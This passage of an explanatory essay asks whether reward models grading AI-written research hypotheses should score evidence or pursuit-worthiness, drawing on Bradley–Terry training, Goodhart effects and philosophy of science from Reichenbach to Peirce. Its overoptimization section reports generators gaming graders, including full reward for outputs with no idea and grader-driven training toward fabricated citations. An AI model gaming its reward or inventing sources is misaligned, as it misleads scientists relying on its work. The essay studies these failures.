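# Should reward models for AI research assistants judge hypotheses by pursuit-worthiness rather than evidence?

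## What a reward model does when it grades a research hypothesis

An AI research assistant is a program that helps with scientific work by searching and summarising papers, proposing hypotheses, and planning or running tests of them. Most current assistants combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools for searching databases and running code. They differ in how much they do alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reserves the word "assistant" for programs under close human direction, and uses other names for software that carries out whole computational projects and for laboratories where a program chooses and runs the physical experiments. People also use the word more loosely for all of these.

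A language model can write a hypothesis in seconds, but testing one may take weeks of laboratory time, and another program often chooses which hypotheses to test. A grader is any automated evaluator that scores hypotheses. A reward model is a grader that developers train to score outputs, and they use its scores to pick among outputs or to train the system that produces them. The dispute is over whether the score should measure the evidence a hypothesis already has or how worthwhile the hypothesis would be to investigate.

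### Where the grader acts

Google's Co-Scientist takes a research goal from a scientist, searches the literature, writes candidate hypotheses, reviews the published evidence for and against them, rewrites the stronger ones and returns a ranked list. Its default criteria are fit with the goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). In one trial, the goal was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of the thirty top-ranked candidates for laboratory testing, and three of the five inhibited the cancer cells. The oncologists did not see candidates ranked below thirtieth at that stage, so most of the selection had already happened in the ranking.

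Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses by tournament. A language model compares them two at a time, and the results update their Elo ratings, as used in chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1200 points. After each comparison, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move if the winner had the lower rating. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) describes a biology system with the same design, in which only the four top-rated hypotheses from each round go on to be tested against the patient data.

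Best-of-N selection is simpler. The system generates N candidates, the grader scores each one, and the system keeps the candidate with the highest score. In *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on research ideas and tried this method with seven ideas per topic.

In reinforcement learning, a generator writes many hypotheses, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) applies this to proposals for AI experiments. Testing a proposal would mean training a model, which takes too much compute to do for every sample, so a second language model predicts the gain from each experiment, and that prediction determines the reward. A grader's mistake does more harm in training than in a tournament, because it changes what the generator writes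 from then on instead of losing just one good hypothesis.

In all of these uses, the reward model scores the hypothesis before the proposed experiment is run, so the score can reflect existing evidence but not the experiment's result.

### How a reward model learns to score

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry objective, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in full. The model gives each output a single number, r. The probability that a reviewer would prefer output A to output B is then

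P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Training adjusts the model to make the reviewers' choices as probable as possible. It reduces a loss that, for each pair, equals −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the reviewer's choice.

A reviewer reads two hypotheses, A and B, about why a battery loses capacity and marks A as the better one. Early in training, the model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. The difference d is −0.6, so the model gives the reviewer's choice a probability P of 0.35, and the loss is 1.04. The training step raises A's score and lowers B's by an amount proportional to 1 − P, which is 0.65 here. Some steps later, the model scores A at 1.4 and B at 0.2. Now d is 1.2, P is 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. Because 1 − P has fallen to 0.23, the next step changes the scores less. After training on many thousands of pairs, the model can score hypotheses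 that no reviewer has seen.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both would not change the result. A score of 1.4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading it as an absolute measure of worth. All seven candidates in a set may be poor, including the one with the highest score.

The method also assumes that one number can capture a preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the Bradley–Terry assumptions, along with consistency (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), and notes that real preferences often violate them. A single number is restrictive for hypotheses because a reviewer may well think A is more likely to be true but B is more worth trying, and the label can record only one preference.

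The mathematics does not determine which judgment a reward model should learn. If reviewers are asked which hypothesis is more probable, the trained score will approximate their sense of the evidence. The same algorithm, run on the same hypotheses, will instead model their testing priorities if they are asked which one they would test first. If a reward model favours well-evidenced hypotheses, it does so because of the question or data that people chose.

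A prompted language-model judge gets its standard from written instructions rather than from training on preference pairs. A developer gives the model a prompt such as "choose the more novel and testable hypothesis" along with two candidates, and the model returns a verdict, usually with an explanation. Both of the tournaments above work this way. The developer can read the criteria and rewrite them in a minute, but it is much harder to see how the model weighs them against each other. A trained reward model's criteria are implicit in its data, and changing them requires collecting new comparisons.

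### What happens under pressure

Either type of score matches real quality only roughly, and it is most accurate on the kind of output its makers had in mind. Selecting or training hard for high scores therefore favors outputs that the score overrates, and past some point the score keeps rising while real quality falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

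*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a generator produces three outputs. Two appear 49 per cent of the time each and have true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2 per cent of the time and has true quality 0.4, but it has a surface feature that the grader overrates. The grader scores the three outputs 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively, so the worst one gets the highest score.

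With those figures, one random draw has an average true quality of 0.74. Best-of-N sampling with N = 7 raises the average to 0.83, because the rare output seldom appears and the grader ranks the other two correctly. With the same grader and N = 100, the average falls to 0.47, because the rare output is nearly always in the pool and always gets the highest score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same rise and fall in real reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using one fixed model as a stand-in for true human preference. More data helps only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the improvement a reward model can deliver grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train it. By that rule, going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 increases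 the improvement by about 11 per cent. The study used general prompts, including code and mathematics, so the exact figure may not carry over to hypotheses. Still, the result suggests that collecting more labels for a badly chosen target would do little to fix it.

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a generator of scientific ideas against a language-model judge that checked whether each idea matched the abstract of a real paper. The generator drifted towards ideas that were overlong or vague, and at one point received full reward for outputs that contained no idea. On 177 examples labelled by experts, 15 per cent of the first judge's rewards were undeserved. The final judge, in which several model instances argue before a verdict, gave no undeserved rewards. However, the researchers had compared successive versions of the judge on those same examples,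 so this result probably overstates its accuracy.

### Two things "judging by evidence" can mean

King's list of what current systems get wrong includes false statements, invented references and plausible hypotheses that no experiment supports. The first two are clearly faults, but nearly every hypothesis lacks experimental support when someone first thinks of it. A demand that graders "judge by evidence" tends to conflate untested hypotheses with errors and fabrications, so these categories need separate names.

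Support is the degree to which the available evidence makes a hypothesis probable. Grounding is whether the factual statements used to present the hypothesis, about earlier work, data or methods, are true and sourced. A proposal can have one without the other.

> This barley strain tolerates salty soil because a fungus in its roots pumps sodium back out. Two field surveys found the fungus in this strain and in none of four salt-sensitive strains. We found no study of whether the fungus moves sodium. Killing it with fungicide and measuring sodium in the leaves would take six weeks.

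Suppose the surveys exist and found what the proposal reports, and a search finds no study of sodium transport. The proposal is then fully grounded, but its support is weak, because the fungus might just happen to thrive in the roots of tough barley.

If the third sentence were replaced with "A 2019 laboratory study showed the fungus exporting sodium", and no such study existed, the hypothesis would have the same support as before, because neither it nor the evidence in the world would have changed, but it would be much less well grounded. A grader that reads only the text and judges how well evidenced the hypothesis looks will nevertheless score the second version higher, and using that grader in reinforcement learning will train the generator to fabricate. Conversely, "smoking causes lung cancer" followed by a made-up citation is badly grounded, even though the hypothesis is about as well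 supported as a hypothesis can be.

Hypotheses do tend to be right more often when their claims are well supported. Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, had language models guess the relation between pairs of biological entities, such as a chemical and a gene, and checked the guesses against later papers. They split each hypothesis and its reasoning into single claims and computed the share that earlier literature or a database of known relations supported. One model, GPT-4o-mini, was right about 61 per cent of the time on chemicals and genes, and 73 per cent when more than four fifths of its claims had support. So checking the claims helps to find true hypotheses, at least where the task is to pick one of three labels, though more than a quarter of the well-supported guesses were still wrong.

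The measure used by Xiong and colleagues penalizes new ideas as a side effect, because it counts the hypothesis itself among the claims that need backing. A proposal with four true background statements and one real conjecture can score at most 80 per cent, while a restatement of published work can score 100. Xiong and colleagues also used the score to choose the best of five candidates. That is reasonable for picking likely truths, but readers would not expect the penalty from the measure's name, which suggests only honesty about sources.

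The vocabulary in this field is not settled. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also scores "grounding", but uses the term for whether a hypothesis follows from what the AI agent has just observed, which is closer to support. It sensibly keeps that score separate from correctness, because a hypothesis can follow from the observation and be wrong, or be right by luck.

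### The question and the possible answers

The dispute is about whether a reward model should score an untested hypothesis by its support or by its pursuit-worthiness. The score will decide whether a scientist ever sees the hypothesis, or whether a generator learns to write more like it. A hypothesis is pursuit-worthy to the degree that what may be learned from pursuing it justifies the time and resources required. Pursuing a hypothesis does not require accepting it, that is, treating it as established or as the best account available. Grounding is not in dispute, because an invented study is a fault in a proposal whatever else the grader rewards, and a grader can check for one without judging whether the hypothesis is true.

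A reward model could score hypotheses by how much evidence supports them. The honest barley proposal would then score badly, and a defender of this approach would say it should, since most ideas with so little evidence turn out to be false and each false one takes someone six weeks to test. A reward model could instead score pursuit-worthiness. The same proposal might then score rather well, because the test is short, either result would teach something, and a positive one could matter to farmers with salty fields. However, the grader would have to estimate all of that in advance, and a generator can learn to write impressive forecasts of importance just as it can learn to write impressive citations.

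The remaining option is to score support and pursuit-worthiness separately, so the barley proposal would be marked as improbable but worth trying. A scientist reading a ranked list can handle two scores with almost no extra effort. But best-of-N selection has to pick one winner, and the usual forms of reinforcement learning need one number per output. In those cases, someone must either decide how much pursuit-worthiness can make up for weak support, or set a minimum on one score and rank by the other.

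## Discovery, justification and pursuit

In the 1940s and 1950s, many philosophers of science thought they could judge how well evidence supports a theory, but not whether an untested hypothesis deserves investigation. They left everything that happens before the evidence is assessed to psychologists. This view had sensible motives, but dissatisfaction with it led philosophers to distinguish between accepting a hypothesis and pursuing it.

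### The two contexts

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach coined the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification". Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, traces them to debates at a 1934 conference in Prague. Another philosopher, Otto Neurath, held that there are no systematic rules for choosing between theories that fit the observations equally well, so scientists have to choose by convention. Reichenbach wanted to show that such choices do follow rules. He conceded that finding a theory is like guessing a riddle, but he thought that the public defence of a theory follows the rules of induction, and that someone could in principle build an "induction machine". A grader that scores hypotheses by their support does roughly what that machine would do.

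Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, used the distinction more broadly, to separate the theory of knowledge from psychology. Because real thinking is vague and skips steps, a philosopher who wants to know whether a conclusion is sound replaces the actual train of thought with one that would justify it. Reichenbach called this a rational reconstruction. One of his examples was a mathematician who finds a theorem in one way and presents it to the public in another. Whether the published proof is valid does not depend on how the mathematician found the theorem.

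Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, made much the same distinction. Despite the book's title, he held that there is "no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas". Logic applies once someone has stated the idea. The scientist then deduces predictions from it and tests them by experiment, and failed predictions falsify the theory.

Popper did allow some assessment of a theory before any experiment. One can check whether it contradicts itself, whether it is testable, and whether it would be an advance if it survived the tests. These checks can rule out hypotheses unfit for testing, but they give little help in deciding which of the rest to test first. Popper said explicitly that logic may address whether a statement is testable, but not whether anyone takes the trouble to test it.

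### The gap between them

Suppose a laboratory has forty consistent, testable and untested hypotheses, and time to test three. How people came up with them is irrelevant to the choice, and the evidence that would justify accepting any of them does not exist yet, but some choices are still clearly better than others. The same problem arises when nobody can test a hypothesis yet, perhaps because its author has not worked out what it predicts, and someone has to decide whether to do that work. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer describe this as the question of which ideas to work on when they are undeveloped or lack conclusive evidence, and neither of Reichenbach's contexts has an obvious place for it.

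Nyrup shows that Reichenbach handled such judgements in two ways. Sometimes he treated them as judgements of evidence. He said Einstein's theory of gravitation was a great discovery even before astronomers confirmed it, because the known facts already supported it. At other times he assigned them to discovery and declined to analyse them, as he did with the analogies that guided Erwin Schrödinger towards quantum mechanics, though he thought them an excellent guide. On this view, a reason for working on an untested idea is either evidence that the idea is true or just a fact about the scientist's psychology.

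Wesley Salmon, a student of Reichenbach's, found this unsatisfying and in 1967 proposed a middle step. Between thinking of a hypothesis and testing it, scientists ask whether it is plausible, which Salmon took to mean how probable it is before the test (its prior probability). A defender of evidence-based grading could use this idea to design a grader that ranks hypotheses by how probable background knowledge makes them, without penalizing them merely for being untested.

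The trouble is that the more probable hypothesis can be the less useful one to test. Popper compared the claim that all planets move in circles with the claim that they all move in ellipses. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so if every orbit is a circle then every orbit is an ellipse, and therefore

P(all circles) ≤ P(all ellipses).

The circle claim is also easier to refute. Any orbit that refutes the ellipse claim refutes the circle claim too, while an elongated ellipse refutes only the circle claim. Popper preferred the more refutable theory even though it is less probable. This is baffling as advice about what to believe, but Nyrup points out that it makes much more sense as advice about what to test.

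The philosopher Larry Laudan, in *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social*, gives a more general form of the argument. Anything that follows from a theory is at least as probable as the theory, and much of what follows from a broad theory is narrow. A judge who cared only about probability would therefore never prefer the broad theory to its narrow consequences, yet scientists often do. Prior probability still matters, because a hypothesis that is almost certainly false is usually a poor use of a laboratory's time, but ranking by probability alone ignores breadth, which scientists reasonably care about.

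### Acceptance and pursuit

Thomas Kuhn reached a similar problem through the history of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used the word "paradigm" for a framework of theory and method that guides a field's research. A new paradigm has few solved problems because hardly anyone has worked in it. If people judged new paradigms only on their relative ability to solve problems, Kuhn wrote, "the sciences would experience very few major revolutions". In *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, Šešelja and Straßer read this passage as being about pursuit, because the scientists Kuhn describes are choosing which paradigm should guide their future research.

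Kuhn was less helpful on how to choose. He said early supporters have to act on faith that the new paradigm will succeed. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, he later listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as standard criteria for choosing between an established theory and an "upstart competitor". He did not expect these criteria to settle the choice, because scientists interpret and weigh them differently. He thought this disagreement was healthy, since a shared low standard would lead the whole field to abandon its theory for each attractive new one, and nobody would try anything new if the shared standard were high. But Kuhn called all of this "theory choice" and did not separate working on a theory from believing it, which made early support for a new theory look more irrational than it was.

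Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) explicitly separates acceptance and pursuit as contexts for judging a theory. A new theory almost always has less support than its established rival, and it gains support through work such as running experiments and refining the theory. If it were rational to work only on the best-supported theory, it would never be rational to do the work a new theory needs to overtake its rival, and every such change of theory would have begun with somebody behaving irrationally. Laudan therefore rejected that rule. *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher, 2022) explains that, when acceptance and pursuit are kept apart, scientists can rationally leave an established theory for one with less support. They can even pursue two theories that contradict each other, which would be absurd if pursuing a theory meant believing it.

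The argument is good, but it proves less than it may seem to. Some new theories have impressive evidence from the start. General relativity accounted for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit as soon as Einstein had the equations, and a judge who looked only at evidence would have counted that in its favour. When a new theory does start with less evidence than its rivals, the argument shows that it must be rational for someone to work on some weakly supported theories, but not which ones. Laudan's own rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, was to pursue the line of research that is currently solving problems fastest, but a hypothesis a language model has just written has no such track record.

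### The bacterial theory of ulcers

Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the stretch of gut just below it. In 1980 doctors generally blamed them on excess acid, which they often put down to stress. They had good reasons. A great deal of research supported the acid theory, as Fleisher notes, and the theory had led to reasonably successful treatments. A well-known study also seemed to rule out bacteria. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no spiral bacteria in stomach biopsies from more than a thousand patients. Many doctors concluded that bacteria could not survive in the stomach.

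Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, began noticing curved bacteria in stomach biopsies in 1979, usually where the lining was inflamed. Barry Marshall, a young doctor at the same hospital, joined him in 1981. At that point they had a correlation, which supporters of the acid theory could explain by saying that bacteria move into already damaged tissue. Fleisher argues that the evidence as a whole still favoured the acid theory, but that Marshall and Warren were rational to pursue the bacterial one.

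Patients were already coming in for endoscopy, so an extra tissue sample cost little. The researchers could drop the idea early if the bacteria had no link with ulcers, and if there was a link, a course of antibiotics might cure a chronic illness. These were reasons to test the theory, but they did not make it any more likely to be true. Marshall seems to have been convinced early on, but someone who gave the theory one chance in ten could have run the same study for the same reasons.

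In 1982 Marshall and Warren took biopsies from 100 patients. At first nothing grew in culture, because the laboratory threw the plates away after two days. Then one set of plates stayed in the incubator over the Easter weekend, and the slow-growing bacteria appeared. In 1984 they reported in *The Lancet* that they had found bacteria in 58 of the 100 patients, including all 13 with duodenal ulcers.

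This was still only a correlation. Marshall, Warren and colleagues published better evidence in 1988, from a treatment trial. Among patients whose duodenal ulcers had healed, 84 per cent relapsed within a year if the bacteria persisted, and 21 per cent if the bacteria were gone. In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize.

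Palmer was wrong despite his large sample. If only one patient in ten had bacteria that his method could reveal, the chance of finding none in a thousand patients would be 0.9 to the power of 1000, or less than 1 in 10^45, so bad luck cannot explain the result. Either the bacteria were absent or the method could not show them, and examining more patients in the same way would not have settled which. Palmer had used a standard stain that shows this bacterium poorly. Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had used a silver stain in 1940 and seen spiral bacteria in more than a third of the stomachs they examined, and Warren used a silver stain too. In 1981, a researcher could reasonably decide to look for the bacteria again without first proving Palmer wrong, because a single flaw might explain his whole result and checking would take little effort.

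In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer argue that the bacterial hypothesis was worth pursuing even in the 1950s. In the popular account, Palmer's study led scientists to abandon the hypothesis, and two outsiders revived it almost thirty years later. Šešelja and Straßer note that many histories treat the study as a turning point, but they argue that its influence was out of proportion to its rigour.

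Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. If they are right, Palmer's study cannot have been the main reason, which is a problem for models of the case, such as Kevin Zollman's, that start from the popular version. The lesson of the case also changes a little. A community can drop an idea without any decisive result against it, because most people have started working on something else.

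Popular accounts also exaggerate how the story ended. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984, but he developed inflammation, not an ulcer. Official medical advice changed within about ten years of the *Lancet* paper, after treatment trials provided much stronger evidence. In 1984, doctors could reasonably decline to accept the theory while Marshall and Warren reasonably pursued it.

### Polywater and the problem of hindsight

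The ulcer case appeals to defenders of unsupported ideas partly because the idea turned out to be right. Polywater looked at least as promising but turned out to be wrong. In the early 1960s the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin found that water vapour condensing in very thin glass tubes could form a liquid thicker than ordinary water. Boris Derjaguin, a prominent chemist in Moscow, reported that the liquid was also denser, froze far below zero and boiled far above 100 degrees. Laboratories in Britain and the United States then made it too. In 1969 Ellis Lippincott and colleagues published infrared spectra in *Science* that they could not match to any known substance, and proposed that the water molecules had linked into a polymer.

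Hundreds of scientists joined the research on polywater. Then Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto analysed samples at Bell Labs and found them heavily contaminated with substances including sodium and chloride. In 1971 Rousseau showed that the infrared spectrum of human sweat closely resembled that of polywater. Derjaguin conceded in 1973 that impurities explained polywater's strange properties.

Polywater in 1969 might well have scored higher on pursuit-worthiness than the bacterial theory in 1981. Several laboratories had produced the liquid, experiments on it were fairly quick, and a new form of water would have mattered to both chemistry and biology. These features therefore do not reliably identify hypotheses that will succeed, and a history that covers only successful hypotheses will not show this.

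Suppose 200 hypotheses looked as promising as the bacterial theory did in 1981, and four of them turned out to be true. Historians write books about those four. Their readers learn that every successful hypothesis looked promising beforehand, so the probability that a successful hypothesis looked promising appears to be 100 per cent. A grader needs the probability that a promising hypothesis will succeed, which is 2 per cent in this example. That may still be enough to justify a cheap test, but nobody could calculate it from the four success stories.

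Philosophers who test theories of scientific rationality against history face a related difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laudan checked his 1977 theory against only seven judgements that he considered obvious, such as that it was rational to accept Newtonian mechanics by 1800. Many theories, including some silly ones, would fit all seven.

Polywater's failure does not prove that chemists were wrong to investigate it, just as the Nobel Prize does not prove that Marshall and Warren were right to begin. The decision to pursue a hypothesis should be judged by what people knew at the time. In the mid-1960s chemists had a strange liquid, no agreed explanation and samples too small to analyse easily, so finding out what it was deserved some effort. But contamination was an obvious possibility, and a thorough search for impurities was a much better use of that effort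 than a theory of how the molecules might link up. The clearest mistake was in accepting the hypothesis, when Lippincott and colleagues announced a new substance before anyone had convincingly ruled out contamination.

### A stage or a question?

People can ask whether a theory deserves more work even after scientists have accepted or abandoned it, as Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer point out in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*. The word "context", though, makes pursuit sound like a period in a theory's life. Laudan tied the context of pursuit to the emergence of new research traditions, and Fleisher generally places it after someone proposes a theory and before scientists accept or reject it. The ulcer case fits that timeline fairly well, but many others don't. Nobody seriously doubts that smoking causes lung cancer, but a funding body can still ask whether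 another study of it would be worth the money. The philosopher Hasok Chang has even argued that phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, was still worth pursuing after most chemists had dropped it.

Reichenbach's contexts were also more than stages. Laudan reads them as a division between whatever bears on a theory's truth and everything else, and complains that Reichenbach put far too much in the second category. In Nyrup's more detailed history, the distinction began in 1935 as one between two activities, finding a theory and defending it. By 1938 it had become one between describing how scientists think and assessing whether their conclusions are justified. Nyrup avoids the word "context" for his own distinctions because generating, pursuing and accepting hypotheses overlap so much in practice.

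Real decisions do not divide neatly into pursuit and acceptance. A doctor who gives antibiotics to an ulcer patient in a trial is testing the bacterial theory and, to some extent, relying on it. Marshall and Warren had to accept other hypotheses to pursue their own, for instance that the silver stain showed bacteria and not debris. Evidence also matters to both judgements. If Palmer's method had been sound, his result would have been a strong reason neither to accept the bacterial theory nor to spend a year on it.

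So it is better to treat acceptance and pursuit as separate questions, which can have different answers for the same hypothesis at the same time. The question about pursuit must also specify who would pursue what, and for which goals, because the answer can change with each. In the general form that Šešelja and colleagues suggest, it is rational for a person or group to pursue something if doing so serves a given set of goals.

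In their paper on Kuhn, Šešelja and Straßer separate the question "Should I pursue this theory?" from the question of whether pursuing it would be in the interest of science. A scientist can think a rival's theory worth someone's time and still have good reasons to spend her own on something else. A reward model given only the text of the barley proposal can at best judge whether somebody ought to run the test. Whether a particular laboratory should run it depends on whether it has the barley, the fungicide and six weeks to spare.

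## Peirce on abduction and the economy of research

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) treated time and money as part of the logic of science decades before Reichenbach separated discovery from justification. He also measured gravity with pendulums for the United States Coast Survey, so he knew what experiments cost. Nyrup quotes a 1903 lecture in which Peirce complained that proposals for hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood", while checking each one takes a lot of time, energy and money. Peirce called the reasoning that brings a hypothesis into an inquiry "abduction", and he thought considerations of economy should govern it.

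### What the schema licenses

In *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, part of his 1903 Harvard lectures, Peirce gave abduction roughly this form:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

In the barley proposal, C is the fact that one strain tolerates salty soil, and A is the hypothesis that a fungus in its roots pumps sodium back out. Peirce used "surprising" in a fairly strict sense. He argued in a 1901 manuscript that a fact calls for explanation only if we had some reason to expect the opposite. Nobody asks why the trees in a forest don't form a regular pattern, but a white crow needs explaining if all the crows we know of are black.

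Peirce meant the conclusion to be weak. He said that abduction asserts its conclusion "only problematically or conjecturally". Abduction allows a scientist to put A on the list of hypotheses to test, but it does not show that A is probable or better than its rivals. One rival hypothesis might be that this strain's roots have a thick outer layer that keeps salt out. That would also make the tolerance a matter of course, so the schema gives a reason to suspect it too.

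Peirce thought a weak argument could still be perfectly logical, as long as its strength was not overstated. By that standard, it is reasonable to conclude from the two field surveys that the fungus may be pumping out sodium, but not that it is.

In Peirce's mature account, support for a hypothesis A comes after abduction. Deduction works out what else would be true if A were true, and induction checks those predictions by experiment. According to Nyrup, Peirce's early writings instead treat abduction as a kind of probable inference that gives its conclusion some support, and in 1902 Peirce admitted that he had confused two kinds of reasoning.

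### Finding, choosing or believing a hypothesis

Philosophers still disagree about what Peirce thought abduction does. Mohammadian's *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy* discusses three readings that Daniel McKaughan distinguished in 2008: abduction might generate hypotheses, select which ones to test, or support the belief that a hypothesis is probably true. The third is close to inference to the best explanation. Confusingly, many philosophers now call that inference "abduction", and *Abductive Reasoning in Science* uses "abductive reasoning" in much the same way.

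Peirce said that abduction forms hypotheses. He imagined a physicist who meets a new phenomenon in the laboratory and could suppose that the planets caused it, or a magic word from the dowager empress of China. There are trillions of such hypotheses, yet Peirce thought a physicist would get nearly the right one within about a dozen guesses. He credited an instinct that evolved because our ancestors needed to guess well about their surroundings. He did not think this instinct was right more often than wrong, and he expected it to be little help with atoms or the cosmos, where good guesses had never helped anyone survive. A language model's guesses come from training on text, so Peirce's evolutionary argument gives no direct reason to trust them.

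In 1958 Harry Frankfurt objected to the idea that the schema describes how people find hypotheses. A already appears in the second line, so whoever uses the schema must have thought of A before drawing the conclusion. Peirce had practically conceded this when he wrote that nobody can conjecture A by abduction until its entire content is in the premise. Douglas Anderson replied that the premise and the conclusion might occur to someone at the same moment. Mohammadian points out that even if they do, the schema does not describe where A came from. For example, we can know that gravity would explain a falling apple without knowing how Newton thought of gravity.

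McKaughan's reading avoids the problem, because if abduction selects among hypotheses that people have already thought of, A can appear in a premise. But the schema alone rules out few hypotheses. In Mohammadian's example, a promised payment of a million dollars would explain why someone is writing a philosophy paper, but that doesn't make the payment worth investigating. The schema also leaves out the cost of a test. It is best understood as an entry requirement that A must explain C. The hypotheses that meet it still have to be ranked, and Peirce ranked them by economy.

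Mohammadian thinks the pursuit reading neglects the guessing instinct, which Peirce called the "sheet-anchor of science". Mohammadian reads abduction as having two phases, in which instinct generates a few plausible hypotheses and economic rules then rank them. Nyrup also connects generation with selection, arguing that people cannot control which ideas occur to them but can decide where to look for ideas and when to stop.

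Nyrup's example is a physics conference in 1956. Judging by mass, certain decays seemed to come from a single particle, but this conflicted with the conservation of parity, which physicists then accepted. After participants discussed several explanations, the chair decided that it was time to "close our minds" and think about tests. Experiments the following year showed that the interactions behind such decays violate parity conservation. It was reasonable to stop looking for ideas and start testing because testing had become the better use of the physicists' time.

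McKaughan and Mohammadian both reject the reading of Peirce's mature work on which abduction justifies belief. They seem right, given how often Peirce insisted that only testing could establish a hypothesis. But the texts give that reading some support. In 1903 Peirce described abduction as "any mode or degree of acceptance" of a proposition as true because it would explain the facts, though just before that he had said that it "commits us to nothing" and only puts a hypothesis on the list of cases to try. He was not consistent enough for a single quotation to settle the matter.

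### Cost, likelihood and other inquiries

Peirce's 1901 manuscript gives his fullest account of how to choose which hypothesis to test. A hypothesis must be testable and explain the surprising facts. The choice among hypotheses that qualify depends on the cost of testing, the likelihood that the hypothesis is true, and its effect on other projects.

In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, an extract from another text of 1901, Peirce remarks that disproving a single hypothesis often takes the life's work of several able people. Ease of testing is therefore a reason to try a hypothesis early. Mohammadian illustrates this with the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who in 1964 and 1965 found an unexplained noise in their antenna that turned out to be radiation left over from the Big Bang. They could check whether New York City was the source just by pointing the antenna at it.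 Checking the pigeons that had nested inside meant removing the birds and cleaning up after them. Ruling out a recent nuclear test as the cause required a long period of observation.

Peirce also wrote that if known facts make a hypothesis objectively probable, that is a reason to test it. But he distrusted the feeling that a hypothesis is likely, because it often just reflects what people already think. He called likelihoods "treacherous guides" and said that nothing had wasted so much research effort as attachment to them. This is a problem for a reward model trained on reviewers' judgements of plausibility, because the labels do not show whether a reviewer knew relevant facts or disliked unfamiliar ideas.

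A hypothesis's effect on other projects matters because most hypotheses fail. Peirce advised scientists to consider what they would have left if one failed, and to look for three qualities: caution, breadth and incomplexity.

Caution means breaking a hypothesis into its smallest parts and risking one at a time. Peirce compared this to the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of a person or thing and the other may ask twenty yes-or-no questions before guessing. If every question divides the remaining possibilities in half, twenty questions are enough to distinguish 2^20, or 1,048,576, objects. Peirce reckoned that this was more than the number of individual objects well known to all educated people. A player who instead guesses one object at a time, such as Napoleon or the Eiffel Tower, can eliminate only twenty objects with twenty questions.

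Peirce thought that physicists could have worked out the theory of light half a century sooner if they had approached it like a good player of twenty questions, asking first whether a ray is the same all along its length and then whether it is the same on all sides. The second question would have led them quickly to polarization. But the game has a fixed set of objects and truthful answers, and each question uses one turn. A scientist may not have thought of the true hypothesis at all, and an experiment that splits the possibilities evenly may cost a hundred times as much as one that eliminates a single candidate.

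A hypothesis has breadth if the same explanation might apply to other subjects. Peirce's example was the kinetic theory of gases, which explains the behaviour of a gas by the motion of its molecules. The theory attracted little attention when it explained only one law about gases, but became much more interesting when it seemed likely to explain a class of other phenomena. Testing a broad explanation in several fields can save repeated work, whether the explanation holds in all of them or only some.

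Peirce favored incomplexity, or simplicity, because a simple hypothesis can be useful even when it fails, not because simple hypotheses are true more often. He had in mind something like a billiards shot that leaves the balls well placed for the next one. Suppose a scientist suspects that a quantity y depends on x according to y = a + bx². Peirce suggested that it may be wise to test y = cx first, even though the scientist expects it to be wrong, because the differences between the simple formula and the data will be easier to interpret.

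### Why test an improbable hypothesis first?

Peirce sometimes went further and recommended a hypothesis because it was improbable. Nyrup quotes him as saying that being easy to refute, if false, far outweighs the "trifling merit of being likely". This counterintuitive advice makes sense when testing the hypothesis takes few resources.

Suppose Penzias and Wilson had given the nuclear test a 60 per cent chance of being the cause and New York a 10 per cent chance, with the remaining 30 per cent for causes nobody had thought of. Checking the nuclear test takes 30 days and checking New York takes one. Each check is decisive, and they stop when they find the cause. The average time spent on the two checks is then:

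- nuclear test first: 30 + (0.4 × 1) = 30.4 days
- New York first: 1 + (0.9 × 30) = 28 days

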